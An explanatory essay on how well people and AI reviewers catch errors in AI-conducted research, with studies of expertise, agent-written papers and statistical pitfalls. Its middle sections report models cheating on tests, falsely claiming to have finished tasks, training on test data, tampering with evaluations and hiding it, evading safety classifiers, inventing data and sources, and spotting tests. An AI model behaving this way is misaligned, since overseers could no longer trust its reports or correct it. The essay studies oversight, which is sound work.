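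Slight evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled people more. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a debugging experiment, AI clearly helped novice programmers, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Overall, participants without AI got more tasks right and fewer wrong.

### Judging work one cannot do

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that a person can understand a field well without being able to practise it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among practitioners. Collins and Evans think much peer review relies on it, because reviewers often haven't practised the exact speciality they are judging.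 If they are right, a person could supervise AI research without being able to run an experiment.

They and their colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge from a group questions a real member and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, usually passed as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch usually failed to pass as people who have it. Collins also took a test after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. He and a physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine physicists in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

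Collins clearly knew a lot of physics, but none of these tests involved finding an error. He passed by answering as physicists would, and he could draw on what he had heard them say over the years. A new result may contain a mistake that nobody has discussed yet. Someone who has listened to physicists for long enough might know which questions to ask about it, and could then be a good checker, but an imitation game can't show that. A fairer test would be to give papers with planted errors to practitioners, people with interactional expertise and outsiders. Training checkers this way could also be slow, since Collins needed decades to learn what he knew.

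Marketing and sales staff who check statistics have neither kind of expertise. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten such staff eight AI analyses of marketing data to assess, each with at least one flaw. None of the ten had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They saw no code, only a plain-language explanation that the researchers had checked for accuracy. Virk and Liu warned the participants that the AI often makes mistakes, had them restate each method in their own words and offered a bonus for finding the most flaws.

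The participants could judge some of the work, and most of the flaws they named involved technical content. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, with an explanation set out in separate steps, eight of nine noticed. When the explanation also listed alternative methods at each step, only four of nine did, possibly because the technical alternatives distracted them.

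But no flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten participants missed some of the serious ones. They had particular trouble noticing what the AI had left out. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, which they must have known about from their own jobs. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. In the second survey, some participants were much better than others at recognising a superior method, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference. The surveys had no comparison group of data scientists, so they can't show how many more flaws an expert would have caught.

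AI reviewers also seem to have trouble noticing omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. To notice a deletion, a reader has to know what the paper should have contained. In the deception project, leaving out the comparison with a one-line prompt would be such an omission.

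### From radiologists to alignment researchers

The mammography experiment gives the clearest estimate of how much expertise helps: when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The data science experiment also suggests that expertise helps, but 20 people are too few to reliably estimate how much. Neither experiment shows which part of expertise helps. Experienced radiologists, for example, have both read more mammograms and heard more colleagues discuss their mistakes. The experiments support the claim that people who can do the work make better checkers, at least when an AI is misleading them, but they don't show that a checker must be able to do all of it.

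Experience might teach alignment researchers less than it teaches radiologists. A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious image showed cancer, while a researcher who misjudges a test of honesty may never find out. But alignment researchers work with AI systems every day and may be more suspicious than radiologists of what an AI tells them.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper on this problem, proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs without telling them, to see whether they catch the flaws. Its author has not run the experiment and thinks most of the design doesn't work in its current form. The post names an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) as the most similar attempt. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective,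 but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for a problem, and they were examining a model rather than someone's research. The experiment also included no non-expert teams, so we don't know how much of the success came from skill in alignment research.

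## What errors have been found in research done by AI?

An AI that does research by itself may make different errors from the ones experimenters plant, and catching them may require different skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two questions that human researchers had spent months on, then asked those researchers to review the agents' papers.

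### Two questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Both questions came from NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not have looked up the answers or learned them in training. The original authors wrote the agent's question without hinting at promising approaches, and graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

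One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a persona, a stable pattern of behaviour in a language model, can be broken down into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings and goes off only when accuracy drops.

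Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full web access. Each agent could hand parts of the work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the tables paper a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

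### What the original authors objected to

The agent working on the tables question tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the original author who reviewed this paper, called that "proof by example". He believed the results because he knew from his own research that those signals fail, but he rejected the conclusion. Someone who only reran the experiments might have confirmed all the results without noticing that they didn't support the conclusion.

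The agent also proposed an alarm that monitors how confident the model's predictions are instead of the model's internals. Nguyen recognised this as either an existing method or part of another one. He could not tell which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public, since a faulty copy could make that method look worse than it is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data that had changed in the real world.

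In the personas paper, the agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), apparently picked by hand. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent mainly measured a trait by counting the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise just because the model had picked up vocabulary from that text. Africa said the agent also needed another control, because it had compared its changes to the weights with random changes but not with the change produced by ordinary training on general instructions.

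Africa's objection to one of the negative results is especially relevant to alignment. The agent had tried to bring out harmful behaviour in the models it trained and had failed. Africa knew from experience that this behaviour is hard to produce even on purpose, and he attributed much of the failure to the agent's small training sets. A reader without that experience could have taken the result as good news about safety.

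These objections draw on different kinds of knowledge. Anyone who reasons carefully about evidence could object to a conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts, or to a measure that overlaps with the training text. Recognising an old method under a new description requires knowing the literature, and treating a failed attempt as weak evidence requires experience of how hard the effect is to produce. Knowledge of the field also helped Africa identify a result worth keeping. Training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, and he knew of no public paper that had reported this.

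### What the AI reviewers noticed

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. One wrote that failing to find an advantage with six hand-designed statistics does not show that none exists, which is essentially Nguyen's point. Another review called the five traits hand-picked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision.

However, the reviews listed the serious flaws next to many minor ones and mostly ended in a "weak reject". The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but left the research design largely unchanged. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents mentioned that verdict in their final reports as important context.

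In these two cases, then, the experts contributed more by judging which flaws were fatal than by noticing the flaws. We can't conclude that AI reviewers can be trusted to notice flaws in general, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The agents also caught some errors without help. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, found the problem each time. In the personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent accepted the result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better story, although most of the collaborators had predicted selective reporting.

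### The repeat run

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of those two days trying out hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again contributed nothing new. However, the agent registered its hypotheses, reported a negative finding honestly and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

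The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or its software. But it is only one more run on one of the two questions, and the original authors' scores that Kirgis and colleagues publish are for the Opus papers. Other features of the design could have made the agents look worse than they are. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews so that others can judge them.

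### Agents that stick to their first plan

A larger audit also found that agents rarely started again with a different approach. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours to improve a language model's benchmark score by training it further. On average, the agents improved the model on every benchmark, but only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1 percent) differed in the training algorithm, the source of the data or the sequence of training stages. In the others, the agent adjusted details such as the learning rate.

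Lim and colleagues added a second AI that examined the trained models and suggested what to do next. In three representative projects, the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. In a project on programming problems, the second AI recommended reinforcement learning (training on a score for the model's own attempts) in 11 of 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them. Instead, it trained 14 successive versions of the model on worked examples.

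Lim and colleagues then went back to the middle of a project on school mathematics and told the agent which other strategy to use. The model reached 65.2 percent, compared with 47.8 percent when the agent had continued on its own. Asking the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative made no real difference. The researchers chose the moment and the alternative after seeing how the original project had gone, so their result shows that a better route was available, but not whether a human supervisor would have spotted it in time.

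A checker who reads the code and recomputes the scores won't find this kind of error, because each training run may be valid and the problem is what the agent never tried. If the agent then writes that a model cannot learn a task, the reader needs to know what a competent researcher would have tried next.

### Contaminated tests, misleading scores and wrong code

Lim and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the older Claude Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or contaminated the data, for example by training on the test data, a form of data leakage. Some of the Fable 5 runs also involved changes to the official evaluation. In one run on competition mathematics, the agent's own evaluation gave a score of 13.3 percent, while the official one gave zero. Lim and colleagues left these behaviours for later study and don't say how common they are.

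Other scores were misleading without any cheating. In one project, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) fell, but the trained model solved only 2 percent of the full benchmark. The untrained model had solved 16 percent of a sample of 50 problems. The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so they aren't exactly comparable, but falling training loss was clearly a poor guide to success. Some agents tested their models on only 20 to 50 problems and got scores that tests on the full benchmark did not confirm.

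In a project on competition mathematics, a forgotten setting cut off the model's answers after 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two trained versions of the model had solved one and two of 30 problems. Both solved seven after the AI agent corrected the setting, so the earlier scores had partly reflected the cut-off rather than the model's ability.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, points out that code can also run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. In the deception project from the first section, suppose the method is meant to train the model only on the assistant's admissions of failure, but the script also trains it on the user's messages. The script finishes, the loss falls and the count of false claims changes, so nothing looks broken. But the result comes from a different method than the write-up describes,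 and the reader would have to compare the code with the description to find out.

Bowkis and colleagues note that AI can write mathematical proofs that look compelling but are false, citing a 2025 paper by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi. A proof can fail at a single step, so reading it for its general idea is not enough to verify it.

### Cheating and false claims of completion

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible task in 29 percent of samples.

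Opus 4.7 cheated 45 percent of the time when nobody told it not to, according to Anthropic's system card. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a developer's summary of the card, reports that a prompt against cheating lowered the rate to 12.5 percent. The older Opus 4.6 also cheated 45 percent of the time by default, but the same kind of prompt lowered its rate only to 37.5 percent. Every figure in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which would fit 40 attempts per model. With 40 attempts, the standard error on a rate of 45 percent would be √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 8 percentage points. The fall to 12.5 percent would then be too large to attribute to chance, but smaller differences between models might mean little.

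The 29 percent for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.4, as 7 percent, so the newer model was about four times as likely to claim it had done something impossible.

Both tests give agents a task they can't complete honestly, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. For the *GPT-5.5* system card, OpenAI replayed real internal coding sessions with both models and looked for misbehaviour. It found behaviour at the second-highest level of severity in 0.01 percent of cases for each model, and none at the highest. GPT-5.5 was more likely than the other model to act as though existing work was its own and to ignore users' limits on what code it could change. Nearly all the extra misbehaviour counted as low severity,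 but in research even a small unrequested change to a grading script could invalidate a result.

Newer figures measure other things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's examples of such behavior include making up research results. If these incidents are independent, a group that gives the model 200 such tasks has roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one incident.

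METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on its software tests than any other publicly available model it had tested. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

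Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and one research task can involve a great many, so we can't compare this figure with OpenAI's 1 in 400. We also can't use either figure to determine whether the 45 or 29 percent has since gone up or down.

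The problem extends beyond cheating on coding tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the model had made up input data, cited sources it had not consulted and reinterpreted problems without saying so. In a research paper, any of these could pass for careful work until somebody opened the data file or looked up the source.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to see

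Bowkis and colleagues think people will find it harder to spot errors in AI research than in human research. One reason they give is that training an AI for approval discourages only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI produces 100 flawed results. Sixty have easy-to-catch flaws, which reviewers find 90 percent of the time, and 40 have hard-to-catch flaws, which they find 10 percent of the time. Reviewers will catch 54 + 4 = 58 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 6 easy-to-catch flaws and 36 hard-to-catch ones will remain. Reviewers will catch only about 9 of these 42, so their catch rate will fall from 58 to 21 percent, although they are as skilled as before.

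In this example, the number of flaws that get past the reviewers still falls, from 42 to 33. Training for approval has made the work better overall, but it has also made a clean review less informative about the remaining flaws. It would do real harm if the AI learned to make flaws less visible instead of removing them, because both can earn approval. The agents in the shadow evaluation did something a little like this within a single project when they responded to criticism by adding caveats. The caveats didn't fool the experts, and Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations while giving it the lowest possible score.

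An AI may also make mistakes no person would make, such as the revealing file name from the first section, `scheming_test.py`. Suppose the model being tested is a coding agent that lists the files in its folder, sees this name and therefore behaves well. The script reports no scheming, and a reviewer who reads it line by line finds the logic correct and the count accurate. The reviewer could rename the file and rerun the test, but only if it occurred to them that the model can read the name.

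Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol said it was in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less often. Nobody in these tests varied the file names, so the figures make the example more plausible but don't show that a file name has this effect. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from clues that are much harder to spot than a file name.

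A strange mistake might also be easier to see than a familiar one, since people often notice what looks out of place. The file name is dangerous because reviewers rarely look there. Bowkis and colleagues don't test whether most AI mistakes are like this.

They add that future alignment work may rest on arguments people can't follow, and that errors in results from similar models may be correlated, which makes it harder to weigh the evidence as a whole. There may also be too much to read. Kong and colleagues mention one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, about one every 2.3 hours. A reviewer who spent three hours on each would fall behind even working around the clock.

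Researchers have measured that system's output and the rates of cheating and false completion on the tests described above. But the claim that reviewers will miss more errors in an AI's work than in a person's rests on an argument about how training works. To test it, researchers could give the same reviewers flawed papers by people and by AI, matched for quality and with the source hidden, and count the flaws they miss in each.

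The shadow evaluation offers some evidence against the argument, at least for current models. The decisive flaws in the two papers, such as hand-picked examples and conclusions that went too far, are familiar from human research, and the experts saw them clearly. But nobody planted those flaws or had a complete list of them, so we don't know how many others the experts missed.

### Which skill catches which error

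The table includes errors that people or AI systems caught in the projects above, and three others listed with the skill that would be needed to catch them.

| Error | Skill | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Concluding from a few failed attempts that nothing can work | Judging how far a result generalises | Original author and AI reviewer |
| A measure that overlaps with the training text | Asking how a score could rise without the property it stands for | Original author and AI reviewer |
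| An existing method presented as new | Knowing the literature | Original author |
| A weak attempt taken as evidence that an effect is absent | Experience of producing the effect | Original author |
| Staying with a strategy that has stopped working | Knowing when to give up an approach and what to try next | Researchers and a second AI, whose advice the agent ignored |
| Training on the test data or changing the evaluation | Tracing where data come from and rescoring with an untouched evaluation | Researchers who analysed the runs |
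| Invented or misreported results | Comparing a report with the raw output | The main agent, when the errors came from its subagents |
| Code that implements a different algorithm | Comparing the code with the described method | Hypothetical example |
| A false proof | Following every step | Would need a reader with this skill |
| A file name that reveals the test | Knowing what the model under test can see | Hypothetical example |

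## Which statistical and baseline checks need a researcher's own judgement?

Viet Nguyen rejected the agent's paper on tables of data although he believed its results. A comparison between two methods can go wrong in a similar way. Every score may be correct, yet the method with the higher score may be no better, because it won by luck, faced a weak baseline, or benefited from a convenient definition of success. Software does the arithmetic, but it uses whatever runs, baselines and definitions somebody gives it.

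### Picking the best of 150

Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods that are all equally good, and each measured score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent reports the highest score. The largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear about 5 points better than it is, even if nobody does anything dishonest.

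The false gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10 and about 3.2 for the best of 1,000, so 10 attempts already produce almost half the false gain of 1,000.

A fresh run of the winner removes the false gain. The winner came first because its random error happened to be large and positive. The fresh run's error is zero on average and played no part in the choice, so the score tends to fall back to the method's true value. If the methods do differ, the fresh run also shows how much of the lead was real. For instance, if true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will first score about 7 points above the average method, then keep about half of that lead in the fresh run.

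The new run has to vary whatever caused the error. Retraining a model with a different random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a run) varies the luck in training. But if the winner scored well because it happened to suit these particular test questions, the same questions will inflate its score again, so the researcher needs new ones. The researcher also has to keep the new result, whatever it is. Rerunning the top ten methods and reporting the best rerun brings back up to 3 of the 5 points.

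A program can count the runs in a log and simulate how large a lead the best one would have by luck alone. It can't do this without the log, and a reader who sees only the best result may not realise that it was picked from several runs. Some researchers disclose this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their agents' best result is the top of roughly 150 noisy scores.

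Even with a complete log, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. An agent that tried one training method with five prompts, three graders and ten saved versions of the model could say that it tested one method. If it was free to report any combination, it chose from 150 scores. (They would probably be similar to one another, so the false gain would be smaller than for 150 unrelated methods.)

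*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether test scores influence which experiment two AI research systems take forward. Normally, researchers make such choices using validation data, a separate set of examples, and use the test data once at the end. The researchers gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged, so a system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before.

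After the reversal, both systems picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores less often. The share fell from 78.5 to 43.5 percent of trials for Agent Laboratory and from 82 to 31.5 percent for The AI Scientist v2. The AI Scientist v2 also picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49 percent of trials, which it never did before the reversal. Both systems ran on models available in 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

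### How much scores vary between runs

A method trained twice usually gets two different scores, even if nobody selects anything. In another invented example, a team trains a model three times with an old method and three times with a new one. The scores for each method have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the new method's average is 4 points higher. The standard error of the difference is

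√(3²/3 + 3²/3) = √6 ≈ 2.45

The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, here 4/2.45, or about 1.6. Six runs minus the two averages estimated from them leaves four degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, t has to exceed 2.78 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the new method could be slightly harmful or very useful, and the team shouldn't conclude either that it works or that it doesn't.

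If the gap and the standard deviation stayed the same, six runs per method would be enough to pass. But the team should choose that number in advance, because a result is more likely to pass by chance if they add runs one at a time and stop as soon as it passes.

Real experiments can be at least this noisy. In their study of agents that train language models, Lim and colleagues ran each setup three times, and the standard deviation reached 10.4 points. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second AI that evaluated its models, then removed one of these at a time. The table shows how far the score dropped after each removal. The standard errors and t values follow from the averages and standard deviations they report.

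| Removed | Benchmark | Drop in points | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | School mathematics | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Journal | Programming | 12.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Library | School mathematics | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Library | Programming | 8.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Second AI | School mathematics | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Second AI | Programming | 20.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Only the last drop exceeds 2.78. By this standard, even a drop of 12.6 points could be chance, although a reader who saw only the averages would probably find it convincing. Still, all six scores fell, which would be a little surprising if none of the three additions helped. But this is weaker evidence than six separate experiments, because all three drops on each benchmark are measured against the same three runs of the full setup. If those runs were lucky, all three drops will look too large. A statistics program can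 allow for the shared runs, but only if someone notices them and includes them in the model.

### What counts as one observation

The standard error depends on the number of independent observations, and choosing that number is often the hardest part. Suppose each of the six models in the invented example answers the same 1,000 test questions, and the averages are 70 and 74 percent. Someone could count all 3,000 answers per method as independent. The standard error would then be √(0.70 × 0.30/3000 + 0.74 × 0.26/3000), or about 1.2 points, and the gap of 4 points would be about 3.5 standard errors. Counting this way makes an inconclusive result look nearly certain without any new data.

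The right number of observations depends on the claim. If the claim is that one trained model is better than another, each question is an observation, because the researcher wants to know how these two models would do on other questions. If the claim is that one training method is better, each training run is an observation, because testing the same run on a thousand more questions doesn't show how the next run would turn out. To claim that the method works on language models in general, the researcher needs to test it on several different models, and three runs on one model count as one observation.

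Questions can also depend on each other. In the deception project from the first section, the team gave the model 100 impossible tasks. Suppose it had written 10 tasks and made 10 variations of each. With *m* variations per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 18 independent tasks (100/5.5). The standard error of 6.3 points from the first section would rise to about 15. Comparing the old and new models task by task can recover some of this precision, since a task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

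Two recent tests of AI reviewers handled this problem differently. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random instead of single errors. This allows for all the errors in one paper being easy to find because the paper is short or clearly written. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and had two models review each manuscript many times. Alharbi grouped the results by error, so that repeated reviews of the same error did not count as new evidence. But this still treats two errors in the same manuscript as independent, and grouping by manuscript would have been more cautious. Both analyses used standard statistical methods, and software would not have flagged either choice.

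### What the new method has to beat

In another invented example, a new method scores 72 and the baseline scores 65 with its default settings. The team then tunes the baseline for as long as it tuned the new method, trying different settings and keeping the best, and the baseline scores 71. Tuning therefore accounted for 6 points of the original 7-point lead, and the remaining point is well within the noise in the earlier examples.

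A researcher has to choose a baseline that fits what the result is supposed to show. If the team in the deception project claims only that its training reduces false claims, the untrained model is a fair comparison. If the team claims that developers should use the training, the training has to beat the easiest alternative, such as adding one line to the prompt. If it claims that the examples of admitting failure cause the reduction, it has to compare them with the same amount of training on ordinary examples. An agent can run all three comparisons, but a researcher has to recognize which one the conclusion depends on. This takes knowledge of the field, because the strongest competitor may be an old method that the write-up never mentions.

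Matching the tuning means giving both methods a similar number of attempts, choosing their settings on the same validation data and testing each once. Otherwise the selection effect favors the method with more attempts. If a method gets 50 attempts and the baseline gets one, luck alone gives the method an advantage of about 2.2 standard deviations, or about 4.5 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. An equal number of attempts isn't always fair, because a method with two settings may need ten attempts while one with eight needs a hundred. An established method may also come with good settings that other people spent years finding.

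Two setups can use the same number of hours but different numbers of tokens, so whether a comparison is fair can depend on which of these someone pays for. Lim and colleagues gave every setup ten hours on the same hardware. The agent with the journal, library and second AI averaged 48.6 percent over three benchmarks, and the same agent without them averaged 33.3 percent. But the first setup also used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens, which could account for part of the gain. The extra tokens probably don't explain all of it, since the last 11 million or so added only 2.1 points on school mathematics, but a baseline with the same number of tokens would have settled the question.

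When a new method combines several changes, researchers usually remove one at a time to see which of them matter, as Lim and colleagues did. This can fail when two parts do the same job. Suppose the full method scores 72, and removing either part A or part B alone lowers the score to 71.5. Both parts look nearly useless, but removing them together might lower the score to 66. Testing every combination would catch this, but ten parts have 1,024 combinations. Someone who understands what the parts do can guess which pairs might replace each other and test those.

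### Gains that a better baseline erased

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, a reviewer that combines several AI agents with tools for checking mathematics, numbers and citations. On astrophysics papers, it caught 70.6 percent of the planted errors. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 61.3 percent with a 978-line prompt that contained Skepthical's own instructions, and the 9.3-point difference was statistically significant. They then gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the prompt. It caught 68.9 percent, and the remaining 1.7-point difference was not significant.

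The shorter prompt was not better in every field. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1 percent with the long prompt and 76.1 percent with the short one, while Skepthical caught 76.7 percent. Picking the better prompt for each field after seeing the results would give the baseline an unfair advantage, just as similar selection can favor the new method. Zubeldia and colleagues report both prompts, so readers can see how much the choice matters. They also disclose that Skepthical makes more calls and uses models from three companies, and that they did not run an equally expensive baseline.

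In Alharbi's study, a baseline that takes one line of code did as well as a language model. The model acted as editor, reading each manuscript with its AI reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the real conference's in 60.6 percent of cases, and so did a rule that accepted every manuscript with an average review score of at least 6. Without this comparison, 60.6 percent might have looked like a modest success. The rule was probably not a demanding baseline. The AI reviewers' average score was at least 7.0 for every group of manuscripts, including the group that the conference had clearly rejected, so a threshold of 6 must have accepted nearly every manuscript.

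Researchers noticed the problem long before AI agents wrote papers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) recounts earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on machine learning in the sciences. They found that errors such as data leakage had inflated the scores of complex modern methods. After they corrected the errors, these methods often failed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical model.

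AI can also make this check without being told to, as the agent working on personas did when it matched the training budgets and had to give up its main claim.

### Deciding what counts as success

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often on METR's software tests, shows how much can depend on a definition. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time:

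| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The last estimate is more than 20 times the first. The first estimate's confidence interval contains neither of the other two, because it only describes how much the answer could vary by chance under one definition. A reader who saw "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" could reasonably think METR had ruled out 71 hours.

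Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard practice, and it suits the question of what the model can do within the rules. It may underestimate this, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the figure instead measures how often the model can get its work past the scoring program. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, leaving them out meant METR lost all its data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

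METR also had to decide what counts as cheating. It included exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids, and it thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model does either. METR trusted none of the three estimates. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

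Definitions that attract less attention than METR's can also change a conclusion. In the deception project, the number of false claims fell from 30 to 24. Suppose the model also said "mostly done" about 2 of the impossible tasks before training and 8 after it. If "mostly done" counts as a false claim, the total is 32 both before and after, and the training has only taught the model to hedge. A script can recount the answers under both definitions in seconds, but someone has to read enough answers to notice the second definition and then decide which one fits the word "deception". Ideally, the team would choose a definition before it sees the results, and report both counts if it can't.

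AI research systems don't always have a good reason for the measure they choose. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one came first in the instructions, the system used only that one in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it used both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the more flattering measure. The choice was arbitrary, which is less worrying than bias, but a reader of the resulting paper would still assume there was a reason for it.

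### What AI reviewers catch

AI systems are good at finding errors that contradict something else in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors such as wrong percentages, altered equations and misquoted sources, and the best systems caught 91 percent of the numerical errors in both fields. But Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments, because these have no clear right answer. A high score on their test is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI would ask for a better baseline.

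Alharbi tested two older models, which caught only 12.1 percent of the planted errors. They caught invalid statistical claims most often, and one of the models found about 70 percent of them. A typical example is a sentence claiming that a method is significantly better but giving a p-value of 0.08, an error a reader can spot from the sentence alone. The sentence would look fine if it gave a p-value of 0.001 that someone had calculated by wrongly counting 3,000 answers as independent.

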